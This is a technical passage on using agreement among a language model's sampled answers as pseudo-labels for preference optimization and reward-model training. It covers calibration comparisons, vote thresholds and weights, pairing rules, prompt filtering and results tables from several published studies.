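Khanbayov and Kurban used charts because a program can draw the same data in many styles and calculate the exact answer to a question about them. Changing the colours, fonts or plotting software doesn't change the correct answer, so any disagreement comes from the model. They drew each chart in eight styles and asked each model 1,050 questions. The models answered at temperature zero, so their answers varied with the drawing, not through random sampling.

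The table shows the percentage of questions that each model got right at different levels of agreement among its eight answers.

| Agreement | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 47.2 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 57.8 | 54.5 | 68.1 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 85.6 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 92.3 |

Accuracy rises steeply with agreement for all three models. But when agreement was between 0.6 and 0.7, the models were wrong more often than right, so a rule that accepts any answer with more than half the votes would produce many wrong labels. Even at the highest agreement, the models answered 8% to 14% of the questions incorrectly.

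Below 0.6, accuracy was close to zero, but we can learn little from this because the study counted a question as right only if more than half of the eight answers were right. That is practically impossible when no answer has more than half of the votes.

### Vote share and accuracy on text problems

For mathematics and logic puzzles, Prasad and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.8 between vote share and accuracy. They suggest that this is why their method performed nearly as well as training with gold labels. The correlation is *Somers' D*, a measure of how well two rankings agree. It is the fraction of pairs of responses in which the one with more votes has higher accuracy, minus the fraction in which it has lower accuracy. A value of 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation.

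The value was 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on the harder MATH problems and 0.92 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. On GSM8K it rose with the number of samples, from 0.39 with two to 0.65 with four, 0.80 with eight and 0.89 with sixteen. With very few samples, answers rarely get more than one vote, so there is little to rank.

These figures somewhat overstate how well agreement tracks correctness, because they cover only the responses with the most and the fewest votes for each problem, which are the easiest to tell apart. A good ranking also doesn't mean that the majority is usually right. The correlation was highest on ZebraLogic, yet the starting model solved only 11.6% of those puzzles.

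A more direct check is to compare the accuracy of the chosen and rejected responses. On MATH, the difference in accuracy rose from 18 to 68 percentage points when Prasad and colleagues raised the minimum vote share for the chosen answer from 10% to 70%. Vote share is clearly related to correctness in mathematics, even for a fairly weak model.

In *MILES*, Tong and Gong (2026) describe a system that collects reusable reasoning instructions from problems on which a model's answers agree, then uses them on problems where the answers conflict. GPT-4.1-mini answered each question ten times, and the system treated the majority answer as correct if agreement was high enough. For several subjects, the table compares the accuracy of these pseudo-labels with the accuracy of voting on every question.

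| Benchmark | Questions with enough agreement | Pseudo-label accuracy | Voting accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 442 of 500 | 96.8% | 89.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 18 of 30 | 94.4% | 59.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 17 of 30 | 76.5% | 53.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 159 of 198 | 79.9% | 72.0% |
| MMLU-Pro Physics | 181 of 200 | 88.4% | 83.0% |
| MMLU-Pro Engineering | 165 of 200 | 83.0% | 72.3% |

Selecting by agreement improved accuracy on every benchmark, but by very different amounts. On AIME, a mathematics competition, one of the 18 selected labels was wrong for the 2024 problems and four of 17 were wrong for the 2025 problems. These are too few labels to show a real difference between the years. The result for GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is more solid, and it is also more worrying because about one label in five was wrong. Each question has four options, so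 the model's mistakes can spread over at most three wrong answers and $L$ can't exceed 3.

Tong and Gong ran GPT-4.1-mini at temperature zero, so agreement was a weaker test than it would be with more varied samples. They also set the required level of agreement slightly below the model's accuracy on a small validation set. This method needs some gold labels, and the threshold is lower on harder benchmarks.

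The wrong labels seem to have done little harm in MILES. Small classifiers decide which stored instruction to use, and Tong and Gong retrained them after removing the AIME 2025 problems with wrong pseudo-labels. Accuracy was 60.0% after this change and 60.3% without it, which is no real difference. Human raters found many sound steps in the wrong solutions, scoring the steps 1.40 out of 2 for correctness on average, compared with 1.85 in the correct solutions. MILES can reuse good steps from a bad solution. This tolerance for wrong labels may not carry over to preference pairs, because they label the whole response. Tong and Gong also caution that agreement may not indicate correctness when the model performs poorly.

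### Other ways to score the clusters

*Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning* (2024) tests the number of clusters as a measure of confidence, as well as the top share, on the reasoning that a confident model gives few distinct answers. It divides the number of clusters by the number of samples and reverses the result, so that fewer clusters give a higher score.

Counting clusters ignores how large they are. Ten samples that split 8–1–1 and ten that split 4–3–3 both form three clusters, so they get the same score, although the largest cluster holds 80% of the samples in the first case and 40% in the second. Cluster size also works for more kinds of question than the count, which the paper notes is not very informative when a question lists its possible answers. With four options there can be at most four clusters, however unsure the model is.

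With some gold labels, a second model can learn to predict from the pattern of agreement whether an answer is right. *Graph-based Confidence Calibration for Large Language Models* (2024) trains such a model on a network of the answers to each question, with links that show how consistent the answers are with each other. With 100 training examples, calibration error was 0.082 and AUROC, the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one, was 0.812. With 4,000 examples, the error fell to 0.029, but AUROC rose only to 0.860.

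So gold labels helped much more with calibration than with telling right answers from wrong ones. This makes sense because a program can learn that unanimous answers are right 85% of the time without learning which ones are wrong. The paper acknowledges that a confidently wrong answer can produce a network like that of a correct one.

### Comparison with token probability

Another measure of confidence is the probability a model assigns to each *token*, or piece of text, that it writes. Khanbayov and Kurban compared agreement with the average logarithm of these probabilities. The table gives the AUROC of each score. The last row, calculated from the differences they report, is for the ordinary method of drawing eight random samples for one unchanged chart.

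| Score | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across eight drawings | 0.864 | 0.858 | 0.907 |
| Token probability | 0.771 | 0.867 | 0.875 |
| Agreement across eight samples of one drawing | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Agreement among sampled answers predicted correctness better than token probability on two models and equally well on the third. Part of that lead comes from how the study defined a right answer. If no answer got more than half of the votes, as happened on 18% to 28% of questions, the study almost automatically marked the question wrong.

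The last row matters more for preference pairs, because developers normally sample repeatedly from one fixed prompt. Agreement among those samples only matched token probability on one model and did clearly worse on the other two. Changing the input exposes mistakes that repeated sampling misses. An earlier run of the experiment supports this. A software fault had drawn every chart with the same plotting library, and token probability did better than agreement on all three models.

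Agreement also did worse than token probability on some kinds of chart. On scatter plots, token probability had an AUROC of 0.903 and agreement across drawings had 0.804. On stacked bar charts, the figures were 0.909 and 0.829. These two kinds of chart also had most of the wrong majorities with $L$ at or near 1, as expected from the condition on $L$. On charts with a logarithmic axis, agreement did better, with 0.969 against 0.835. The two scores' errors only partly overlap, and combining the scores improved on token probability alone for every model, by 0.027 to 0.103.

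*Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores a solution by averaging the probabilities of only the tokens in its final answer. The score was tested on RewardMATH, where the task is to pick the one correct solution from ten written by various models. A vote would be useless there, since nine of the ten are wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the score picked the correct solution 27.1% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. A score based on the probability of the whole text picked it 2.1% of the time, which Du and colleagues attribute to the many irrelevant tokens it includes.

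Answer-token probability can also mislead, because the model calculates it after reading the reasoning. If the reasoning leaves out the appetizer and arrives at 96 dollars, the model is very likely to write 96 next. A high probability may therefore show only that the answer fits the reasoning, whereas a vote tests whether other lines of reasoning reach the same answer.

Token probabilities may also be unreliable after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw language model into an assistant, according to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026). The paper lists agreement among samples as one alternative. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) warns about adding up the probabilities of the texts in each cluster and rescaling the totals to sum to one. Even if the model assigns every sampled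 text a low probability, rescaling can give one cluster a large share and make the model look confident.

### Comparison with stated confidence

Developers can also ask a model how sure it is, but this usually works worse than counting votes. In the chart study, the calibration error was 0.28 to 0.34 for stated confidence and 0.16 to 0.21 for agreement among ordinary samples. Khanbayov and Kurban rescaled all the scores before comparing them, so these figures are more useful for ranking the methods than for measuring their calibration. Du and colleagues found something similar when they asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to assess solutions. On RewardMATH, the model identified the correct solution 13.3% of the time by giving scores and 16.6% of the time by answering yes or no, compared with 27.1% for answer-token probability.

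Wang, Xiao and colleagues asked their five commercial models to give a percentage confidence with each answer. Held-out agreement had a lower calibration error than stated confidence in 12 of the 15 combinations, often by a wide margin. For GPT-5.4 on SimpleQA, the errors were 0.18 for agreement and 0.52 for stated confidence.

Stated confidence had the lower error in the other three comparisons. The difference was tiny for Mistral's model on a set of questions about obscure people and things. It was clear in the other two, which both used Claude. On SimpleQA, Claude's error was 0.20 for stated confidence and 0.35 for held-out agreement. Claude consistently gave the same wrong answers but reported more doubt than its consistency implied. Wang, Xiao and colleagues think its stated confidence just happened to be closer to its accuracy, and point out that a developer could not tell this from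 the stated confidence alone.

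## How do clusters become preference pairs?

After grouping and counting a prompt's samples, a developer still has to choose which two responses to pair, how much weight to give the pair, and whether to use the prompt at all. In the example of ten samples, the answer is 1/2 in five, 1/3 in three and 1/4 in two. The chosen response comes from the 1/2 cluster, and the rejected one could come from either of the others. A cautious developer might drop the prompt because only half the samples contain the most common answer.

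### The algorithm

In Self-Consistency Preference Optimization, Prasad and colleagues add a threshold, weights and repeated rounds to the basic procedure:

1. Draw $k$ samples from the current policy for each prompt and count the votes for each answer.
2. Drop the prompt if the largest cluster has fewer votes than a threshold, $\tau$.
3. Pick a response at random from the largest cluster as the chosen one.
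4. Pick a response at random from the smallest cluster as the rejected one.
5. Give the pair a weight equal to its vote margin.
6. Train the policy on all the pairs, then go back to step 1 with the trained policy.

With the threshold at half of $k$, the ten-sample prompt just passes, because 1/2 has five votes. The procedure pairs one of the five 1/2 responses with one of the two 1/4 responses, with a weight of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. It leaves out the three 1/3 responses. Each response in the pair includes its reasoning, so the policy trains on whole solutions.

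Prasad and colleagues ran two rounds with eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 models at a temperature of 0.7. The table lists their other settings, with the thresholds converted to votes.

| | GSM8K | MATH | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per prompt ($k$) | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Votes needed, first round | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Votes needed, second round | 6 | 5 | 8 |

An answer to a ZebraLogic puzzle is a completed grid, and two samples match only if every cell agrees. Matches were rare at first, so these puzzles got more samples and a low initial threshold. The thresholds rose in the second round because training had made the models more consistent.

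### The weighted loss

Training minimises this loss for each pair:

$$L = -w \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right) - \frac{\alpha w}{|y^+|} \log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$$

The first term is the DPO loss multiplied by the weight $w$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy at the start of the round. In the second term, $|y^+|$ is the length of the chosen response in tokens, so the term measures how improbable that response is under the policy, averaged over its tokens. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Prasad and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.5.

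The second term is needed because the DPO loss depends only on how the two responses change relative to each other. Suppose training halves the probability of the chosen response and divides that of the rejected response by ten. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the implied probability that the chosen response wins rises from 0.50 to 0.69, so the DPO loss falls even though the policy is now less likely to write the chosen response.

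In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-chat on pairs built from gold labels. With DPO alone, the probability of the chosen solutions fell during training, and the model reached 61.8% on GSM8K. With the second term added, the probability rose and the model reached 73.1%. Training only on the chosen solutions gave 65.2%, so both parts of the loss seem necessary. Pang and colleagues suggest that this last method did worse because it also raised the probability of the rejected solutions.

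The weight multiplies both terms. At the start of a round, the DPO term is 0.69 for every pair before weighting. For the pair with 1/2 chosen over 1/4, the weighted term is 0.21. A prompt whose ten samples split nine to one has a weight of 0.8 and a weighted term of 0.55, so it has more than two and a half times as much influence on the policy. A tie has a weight of zero and no effect. In a version that mixes labelled and unlabelled prompts, pairs built from gold labels get a weight of 1.

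### Unanimous prompts yield no pair

If all the samples give the same answer, they form a single cluster, and there is no smaller cluster to supply the rejected response. The method therefore produces no preference pairs from the prompts on which the model is most consistent. This happens more often as training goes on, because training on majority answers makes the samples agree more.

When Prasad and colleagues could not find a response to reject, they drew eight more samples at a temperature of 1.2. Suppose the first eight answers to the restaurant problem are all 108 dollars. If one of the extra samples has 96 dollars as its answer, it can be the rejected response. Pang and colleagues likewise raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 after the second round, hoping to get enough wrong answers.

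These extra responses probably make easy negatives. The model rarely writes them at ordinary temperatures, so it has little to unlearn. They may also contain odd wording unrelated to the mistake, and the model could learn to avoid that wording instead of the mistake.

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) create no pair when all of the model's answers to a prompt agree, but they save the responses. If a later vote on the same prompt picks a different answer, their method discards the new pairs and trains the policy to reproduce the saved responses. On MATH500, this raised the accuracy of a small Llama model from 56.3% to 58.4%. The method preserves an early unanimous answer even when it is wrong.

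### What the threshold selects for

A higher threshold widens the accuracy gap between chosen and rejected responses but leaves fewer pairs. The table shows how this trade-off affected training in Prasad and colleagues' tests on MATH.

| Threshold | Votes needed out of 8 | Pairs | Accuracy gap (points) | Test accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1k$ | 1 | 6,700 | 18 | 15.4% |
| $0.3k$ | 3 | 2,400 | 44 | 16.3% |
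| $0.5k$ | 4 | 1,800 | 57 | 17.4% |
| $0.7k$ | 6 | 700 | 68 | 14.8% |

The lowest threshold filters out nothing, since every answer has at least one vote. Test accuracy peaked at $0.5k$. At $0.7k$ the pairs were the cleanest, but the trained model barely beat the untrained one, which scored 14.5%. Prasad and colleagues suspect that 700 pairs were too few and too similar. The experiment changed the quality and number of pairs together, so a strict threshold might still work well for a developer with enough prompts to have plenty of pairs left after filtering.

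They also chose the threshold by its accuracy on held-out problems with gold labels, although making the pairs doesn't require such labels.

A threshold also favours easy prompts. In the first round, the same rule of four votes out of eight produced 5,300 pairs from the original GSM8K problems and only 600 from an equal number of MATH problems. The rule tends to discard the hard problems on which the model most needs to improve. In the second round, the original GSM8K problems produced only 1,400 pairs, probably because the threshold was higher and more of the votes were unanimous.

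### What the weight selects for

Weighting pairs by vote margin also favours easy prompts, but it keeps prompts with close votes and gives them less influence. Prasad and colleagues compared this weighting with giving every pair a weight of 1. They evaluated each model's single answer, generated by taking the most likely token at each step, and the answer chosen by a vote among eight samples.

| Test and round | Single answer, unweighted | Single answer, weighted | Vote of eight, unweighted | Vote of eight, weighted |
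|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first | 58.5% | 61.0% | 69.1% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K, second | 62.6% | 63.9% | 69.9% | 71.1% |
| MATH, first | 15.9% | 17.4% | 25.3% | 25.7% |
| MATH, second | 18.7% | 19.7% | 25.6% | 24.6% |

Weighting improved the accuracy of single answers in all four comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points. It improved the accuracy of voting in three, but lowered it by a point in the second round on MATH. The gains are small (1.3 points on GSM8K is about 17 test problems) but mostly consistent. The zero weight for ties also matters, because votes produced more ties than ArmoRM, a reward model that Prasad and colleagues used for comparison, though they ranked fewer pairs in the wrong order.

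Wang, Wang and colleagues use the vote to weight the pairs within each prompt. Their method puts more weight on pairs that the policy already ranks as labelled, especially when the majority is weak. Those pairs cause smaller updates, so a weak majority changes the policy less. Adjusting the strength of this weighting to the vote, rather than fixing it, raised the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model from 72.3% to 73.3% on MATH500 and from 42.0% to 45.8% on 83 problems from AMC, a mathematics competition.

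### Which responses to reject

A rejected response taken from the smallest cluster is a clear negative, an answer the model seldom reaches. The second-largest cluster would instead supply a *hard negative*, one that is difficult to tell from a good response. In the ten-sample example, the hard negative is the answer 1/3, which appears in three samples. Learning to avoid it could therefore improve the model more than learning to avoid 1/4.

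The hard negative is also riskier. In the restaurant example from the last section, the model's most probable answer is 96 dollars, the correct 108 comes second and 106 is the least probable. If the votes follow that order, taking the rejected answer from the smallest cluster gives the pair 96 over 106, in which both answers are wrong. Taking it from the second-largest cluster gives 96 over 108, which trains the model away from the correct answer.

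In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) paired the majority answer with a different answer picked at random. They used these pairs to train a judge of answers about images, sampling 16 answers per question and requiring at least five to be identical. They preferred wrong answers the model had produced to edited ones, because changing "The answer is A" to "The answer is D" can make a pair too easy for the judge to learn anything from.

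Other methods take several pairs from each prompt. *HS-STaR* (2025) uses gold labels to sort responses into correct and incorrect sets, and makes as many pairs as the smaller set has responses. Pang and colleagues go through the correct and incorrect responses in parallel, starting a list again when it runs out, until they have ten pairs. Wang, Wang and colleagues match majority responses with any of the others from 32 samples and keep eight random pairs. The table applies each pairing rule to the ten-sample example, treating 1/2 as correct where a method uses gold labels.

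| Pairing rule | Pairs | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster against smallest | 1 | 1/4 |
| Majority against a random different answer | 1 | 1/3 or 1/4 |
| One-to-one | 5 | 1/3 three times, 1/4 twice |
| Parallel lists, ten pairs | 10 | The same five pairs, each used twice |
| Every majority response against every other | 25 | 1/3 fifteen times, 1/4 ten times |

Pairing every majority answer with every other answer gives $m(n-m)$ pairs for a majority of $m$ among $n$ samples. Ten samples give 25 pairs when they split five to five, but only nine when they split nine to one. Without a limit per prompt, the most divided prompts contribute the most pairs, which is the opposite of what margin weighting does. A fixed limit, such as the eight pairs that Wang, Wang and colleagues keep, removes most of this effect.

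The 25 pairs also contain much less information than 25 separate prompts. They reuse the same ten responses, and if the answer 1/2 is wrong, the chosen response is wrong in every pair. When Pang and colleagues doubled the number of pairs per problem, accuracy after one round rose from 73.1% to 74.8%. Accuracy reached 78.0% after a second round with newly drawn samples.

Splitting responses into the majority and the rest separates correct from incorrect answers fairly well. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) analyzes 2,226 responses to 742 problems, written by models that debated each other. Majority responses were correct 68.0% of the time and minority ones 28.1%. Splitting the responses by token probability instead gave 51.5% and 33.2%, and produced usable pairs for half as many problems. Even with the majority split, about a third of the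 responses eligible to be chosen were wrong.

It is less clear how much the choice of rejected response matters. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and relatively little on the quality of the rejected ones. If this also holds for pairs chosen by voting, whether the majority answer is right matters more than which minority answer is rejected.

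*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) finds that the choice of rejected response is critical. When samples are scored with a reward model, it reports, pairing the best with the worst stops helping as the number of samples grows. Rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the mean score works better. The two findings may be compatible, because the worst sample becomes more extreme in a larger set. If scores follow a bell curve, the worst of eight samples is on average 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 100 is 2.5 below. The advice to reject a response two standard deviations below the mean therefore matters only for sets of roughly 30 samples or more. Votes probably behave similarly, since an answer that appears once in 64 samples is more likely to be a fluke than one that appears once in eight, which may be a common mistake.

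Chosen and rejected responses can also differ in ways unrelated to correctness, such as length. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes pairing the responses that a judge model scored highest and lowest, and excluding any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. The same length limit would be easy to apply to pairs built from votes.

### Generating and filtering new prompts

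Strict thresholds discard many prompts, so Prasad and colleagues had a model write more. For mathematics, they showed Llama-3 8B Instruct four existing problems and asked for a new one of similar difficulty. For logic puzzles, they asked it to change features such as names and drinks. The model did not have to supply answers, because the vote would later select them. Some new problems were unsolvable, and the vote threshold was meant to remove them. In the second round on MATH, 2,500 of the 3,700 pairs came from new problems.

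Asking the model to answer each problem it writes makes a better filter possible. In *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), the model reasons its way to a new problem and solves it in the same output. The method then samples fresh solutions and keeps the problem only if their most common answer matches the original one. Yu and colleagues compared this filter with one that requires the most common answer to get at least half of the votes. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on the surviving problems, using reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs, and averaged its accuracy over three mathematics tests and one science test.

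| Filter | Problems kept | Accuracy | Accuracy with 893 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 53.0% | 50.9% |
| At least half of the votes | 4,034 | 55.1% | about 53% |
| Majority matches the original answer | 2,926 | 57.2% | 54.2% |

The matching filter kept the fewest problems but did best, even when all the sets were the same size. Yu and colleagues argue that the original answer draws on extra information because the model worked it out while designing the problem. If so, agreement between that answer and the vote is stronger evidence than agreement among solutions written from the problem alone. The filter can still reject a sound problem because it is too hard for the model.

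Some methods also set an upper limit on agreement, to avoid problems that are too easy. *V-Zero* (2026) generates multiple-choice questions about images and keeps those where the most common answer makes up 30% to 80% of the model's samples, as "challenging yet solvable". But moderate agreement is weak evidence that a question is solvable. If a model guesses at random among four options, the most common answer's share of eight samples falls in that range about 96% of the time.

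Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Questioning the Questions* that this kind of filter can make the prompts worse. They studied R-Zero, a system in which one model writes mathematics questions and another learns to solve them, and used GPT-5.6-Sol to check samples of 200 questions. The proportion of valid questions, those without contradictions or missing information, fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed the filter of 0.3 to 0.8 were valid.

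A likely reason is that samples fill the gap in a flawed question in different ways, which splits the vote, while nearly all samples give the same answer to a sound and easy question. The upper limit then discards the sound question and keeps the flawed one. A simple minimum, such as the one Prasad and colleagues used, avoids this problem but still includes easy questions from which the model may learn little.

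Li and colleagues trained a model on 1,273 questions, 507 of which were invalid, and its average accuracy on seven mathematics tests was 46.5%. When they repeated the training with those 507 questions repaired, accuracy rose to 49.9%. To filter out invalid questions, they train the solver to answer "INVALID" when a question is flawed, and discard the question if more than half of nine responses do so. The solver learns this from examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol, so the method initially depends on a stronger model.

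Vote shares also don't show whether questions repeat. In a sample of 200 filtered questions from R-Zero's fifth round, 59.5% belonged to three types of problem, with the wording or numbers changed. R-Zero penalised questions with similar wording, but it treated the most common type as 22 separate groups. To catch such repeats, Li and colleagues have a model compare each new question with eight others, and they withhold the question writer's reward if any of the eight poses the same kind of task.

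## What does a reward model learn from these pairs?

Prasad and colleagues used their pairs to train the policy directly, but the same pairs can train a separate reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. To judge one solution by voting, a developer has to sample several more solutions to the same problem. A reward model scores the solution without the extra samples. It can score answers to new prompts, including answers from other models, and a developer can reuse it to pick the best of several answers or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. It can also rank two solutions that reach the same answer and so would tie in a vote.

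Each vote covers one prompt, but a reward model learns from thousands of prompts together, so some labelling errors can cancel out. Suppose the vote picks the wrong solution in 30% of pairs, and nothing in the text shows which pairs those are. The loss is then lowest when the reward model gives the correct solution a 70% chance of winning, which means scoring it 0.85 higher, so the ranking is still right. Errors that follow a pattern don't cancel out. If most samples leave the appetizer out of restaurant bills, the reward model can learn to prefer solutions that leave it out, even for bills that were not in its training data.

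### Putting vote confidence into the loss

The ordinary loss does not depend on whether the chosen response won by nine votes to one or by five to two. A developer can use the vote counts to change this in three ways. Let $\Delta$ be the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.

- A *filter* drops pairs with too little agreement and keeps the ordinary loss for the rest.
- A *weight* multiplies the loss by a number such as the vote margin, which gives $-w \log \sigma(\Delta)$.
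- A *soft target* replaces the certainty that the chosen response wins with a probability, $q$:

$$L = -q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-q) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) takes $q$ from the fraction of voters who preferred the response, such as 70%. The Bradley-Terry model can turn vote counts into a probability even though votes on answers don't compare two responses directly. In the model's basic form, which Lambert sets out, each item has a strength, and its chance of beating another is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. With vote counts as strengths, five votes against two give a $q$ of 5/7, or about 0.71.

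The table compares the methods on two pairs, each from a prompt with ten samples. In both pairs, the reward model already scores the chosen response 1.0 higher than the rejected one. The figures are gradient sizes, which measure how strongly training on the pair increases that difference.

| Method | Five votes against two | Nine votes against one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Filter, at least six votes needed | 0 | 0.27 |
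| Weight equal to the vote margin | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Soft target from the vote counts | −0.02 | 0.17 |

The weight reduces the upward push on the score difference but never reverses it, so the difference keeps growing as long as training continues. The soft target reverses the push once the difference passes the logarithm of $q/(1-q)$, which is 0.92 for the first pair and 2.20 for the second. A reward model that fitted every soft target exactly would return the logarithm of an answer's vote count, plus a constant for each prompt. It would predict the vote quickly, including where the vote is wrong.

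The soft-target loss equals $-\log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-q)\Delta$, the ordinary loss plus a penalty on large score differences. *GRAM* (2025) derives this form for *label smoothing*, which uses the same $q$ for every pair. The paper notes that smoothing has often failed to help language models, but reports that it was critical for training its reward models.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared ways of training a reward model on how strongly annotators preferred one response to another. Annotators chose the better of two responses and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, scored from 1 to 3. The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter Llama reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each have a better and a worse response. The ordinary loss gave a score of 91.5%, and multiplying the loss by the preference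 strength gave 92.7%. Subtracting the strength from $\Delta$ inside the logistic function, which demands a larger score difference for stronger preferences, also gave 91.5%. When they started from a model already trained to rate helpfulness, multiplying by the strength gave 93.7%, compared with 92.7% for the ordinary loss.

They also filtered the data, dropping tasks on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference on average. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. These results favour weighting by vote margin only indirectly, because the annotators rated how much better a response was. A vote margin instead indicates how sure the policy is, and a wrong answer can win by a wide margin.

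### Judges trained on majority answers

Few published studies train a separate judge model using only votes as labels. Most of the evidence on vote labels comes from training the policy directly. Most of the related work listed in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) trains the policy using its own votes, confidence or judgements. The image judge that Lin, Hu and colleagues trained on majority answers is one exception.

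Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, describe another, in which one model learns both to solve mathematics problems and to verify solutions:

1. The model samples 32 solutions to a problem and finds the majority answer.
2. It checks up to eight of the majority solutions, writing out its reasoning and ending each check with "correct" or "incorrect".
3. If most of these checks accept the majority answer, the problem stays in the training set.
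4. The model checks a solution with the rarest answer the same number of times.
5. Reinforcement learning rewards it for accepting the majority solutions and rejecting the rare one.

Pan and colleagues show that using equal numbers of each makes this training equivalent to an implicit form of preference optimization.

On MATH500, the accuracy of these checks rose from 54.0% to 86.5% for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Part of that rise comes from better solutions. After training, 76.8% of the model's first attempts were correct, so a verifier that accepted everything would score 76.8%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the verifier's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 58.8%. Only 14.6% of the trained model's solutions were right, so a verifier that rejected everything would have done better, scoring about 85%. In a smaller Qwen model, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier rejected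 rose from about 22% to nearly 50% during training, while it wrongly rejected about 5% of correct ones.

The skill also transferred to solutions from other sources. On the mathematics part of RewardBench, a three-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 58.6% to 70.0%, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo's 67.3%. The two Qwen models gained about ten points each but reached only 56.4% and 60.9%.

Two variants failed in ways that matter for reward models. When Pan and colleagues combined majority labels with an older training method that did not balance the two classes, the verifier came to reject nearly every solution. They attribute this to majority solutions resembling one another while wrong ones vary, so that the verifier learned too much about the wrong ones. When they removed the written reasoning, the checks shrank within 100 training steps from over 500 tokens to little more than "The answer is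 correct", and accuracy suffered. An ordinary reward model writes no reasoning, so the good results from *CoVerRL* may not carry over to it.

### Surface features of majority answers

A reward model learns whatever separates chosen responses from rejected ones, even if the difference has nothing to do with correctness. For example, if 80% of the chosen responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens (*RRM*, 2024).

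Majority and minority solutions probably differ in several such ways. A solution can fall outside the largest cluster just because it is cut off at the length limit or puts its answer in an unusual format. When all the answers to a prompt agree, raising the temperature to find a rejected response adds odd wording to the rejected side. Question difficulty is the same for both responses in a pair, so the reward model can't lower its loss by scoring easy questions higher. However, thresholds and vote weights favour easy questions, so the reward model learns mostly from those and may be unreliable on hard ones.

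In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that leading reward models' scores barely changed when the problem statement was missing. The scores changed much more when numbers in the solution were altered or its reasoning flow was disrupted. They conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent. Such a reward model would miss many wrong majority answers. For example, the arithmetic in the restaurant bill without the appetizer is coherent, and the omission is visible only by comparison with the question.

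Training only on the clearest pairs may make this problem worse. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same human-labelled pairs and measured the strength of each preference by the models' average score difference. This measure tracked label quality well. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest average difference, 54.4% of pairs near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 lowest. They then trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data. The tenth with the strongest preferences had the most reliable labels but did not give the best reward model, because the training loss fell quickly to zero as the model learned surface patterns. Soft labels kept the loss above zero and clearly improved the result.

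A strict vote threshold may also leave pairs that are correctly labelled but easy to tell apart by style, which is a reason to combine the threshold with soft targets.

### Confidence from an existing reward model

Two methods from 2024 calculated confidence from a reward model's scores. Both need a reward model that already works reasonably well, so they usually have to start from human labels.

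He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, adapted pseudo-labelling to preference pairs. They trained a model on a small labelled set to predict which of two responses was better. The model then labelled the remaining pairs, and they kept those whose label it gave a probability of at least 0.8. They trained it on the original labelled pairs and the kept pairs together, then repeated the process, for three rounds in all. They argue that the threshold is essential because training on all of a model's own predictions would only reproduce the same model.

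| Model | Human-labelled pairs used | RewardBench before | After three rounds | With all human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| PairRM | none added | 58.0% | 70.1% | not tested |

Llama3-8B came within about two points of full supervision with a sixteenth of the labels. PairRM needed no new labels because it was already a reward model, but its gains were uneven. Its accuracy rose slightly on ordinary chat but fell from 53.3% to 43.0% on harder chat comparisons. He and colleagues explain that the ordinary chat test favours long responses, while the harder one favours simple ones. Self-training seems to have strengthened PairRM's preference for length along with its useful judgements.

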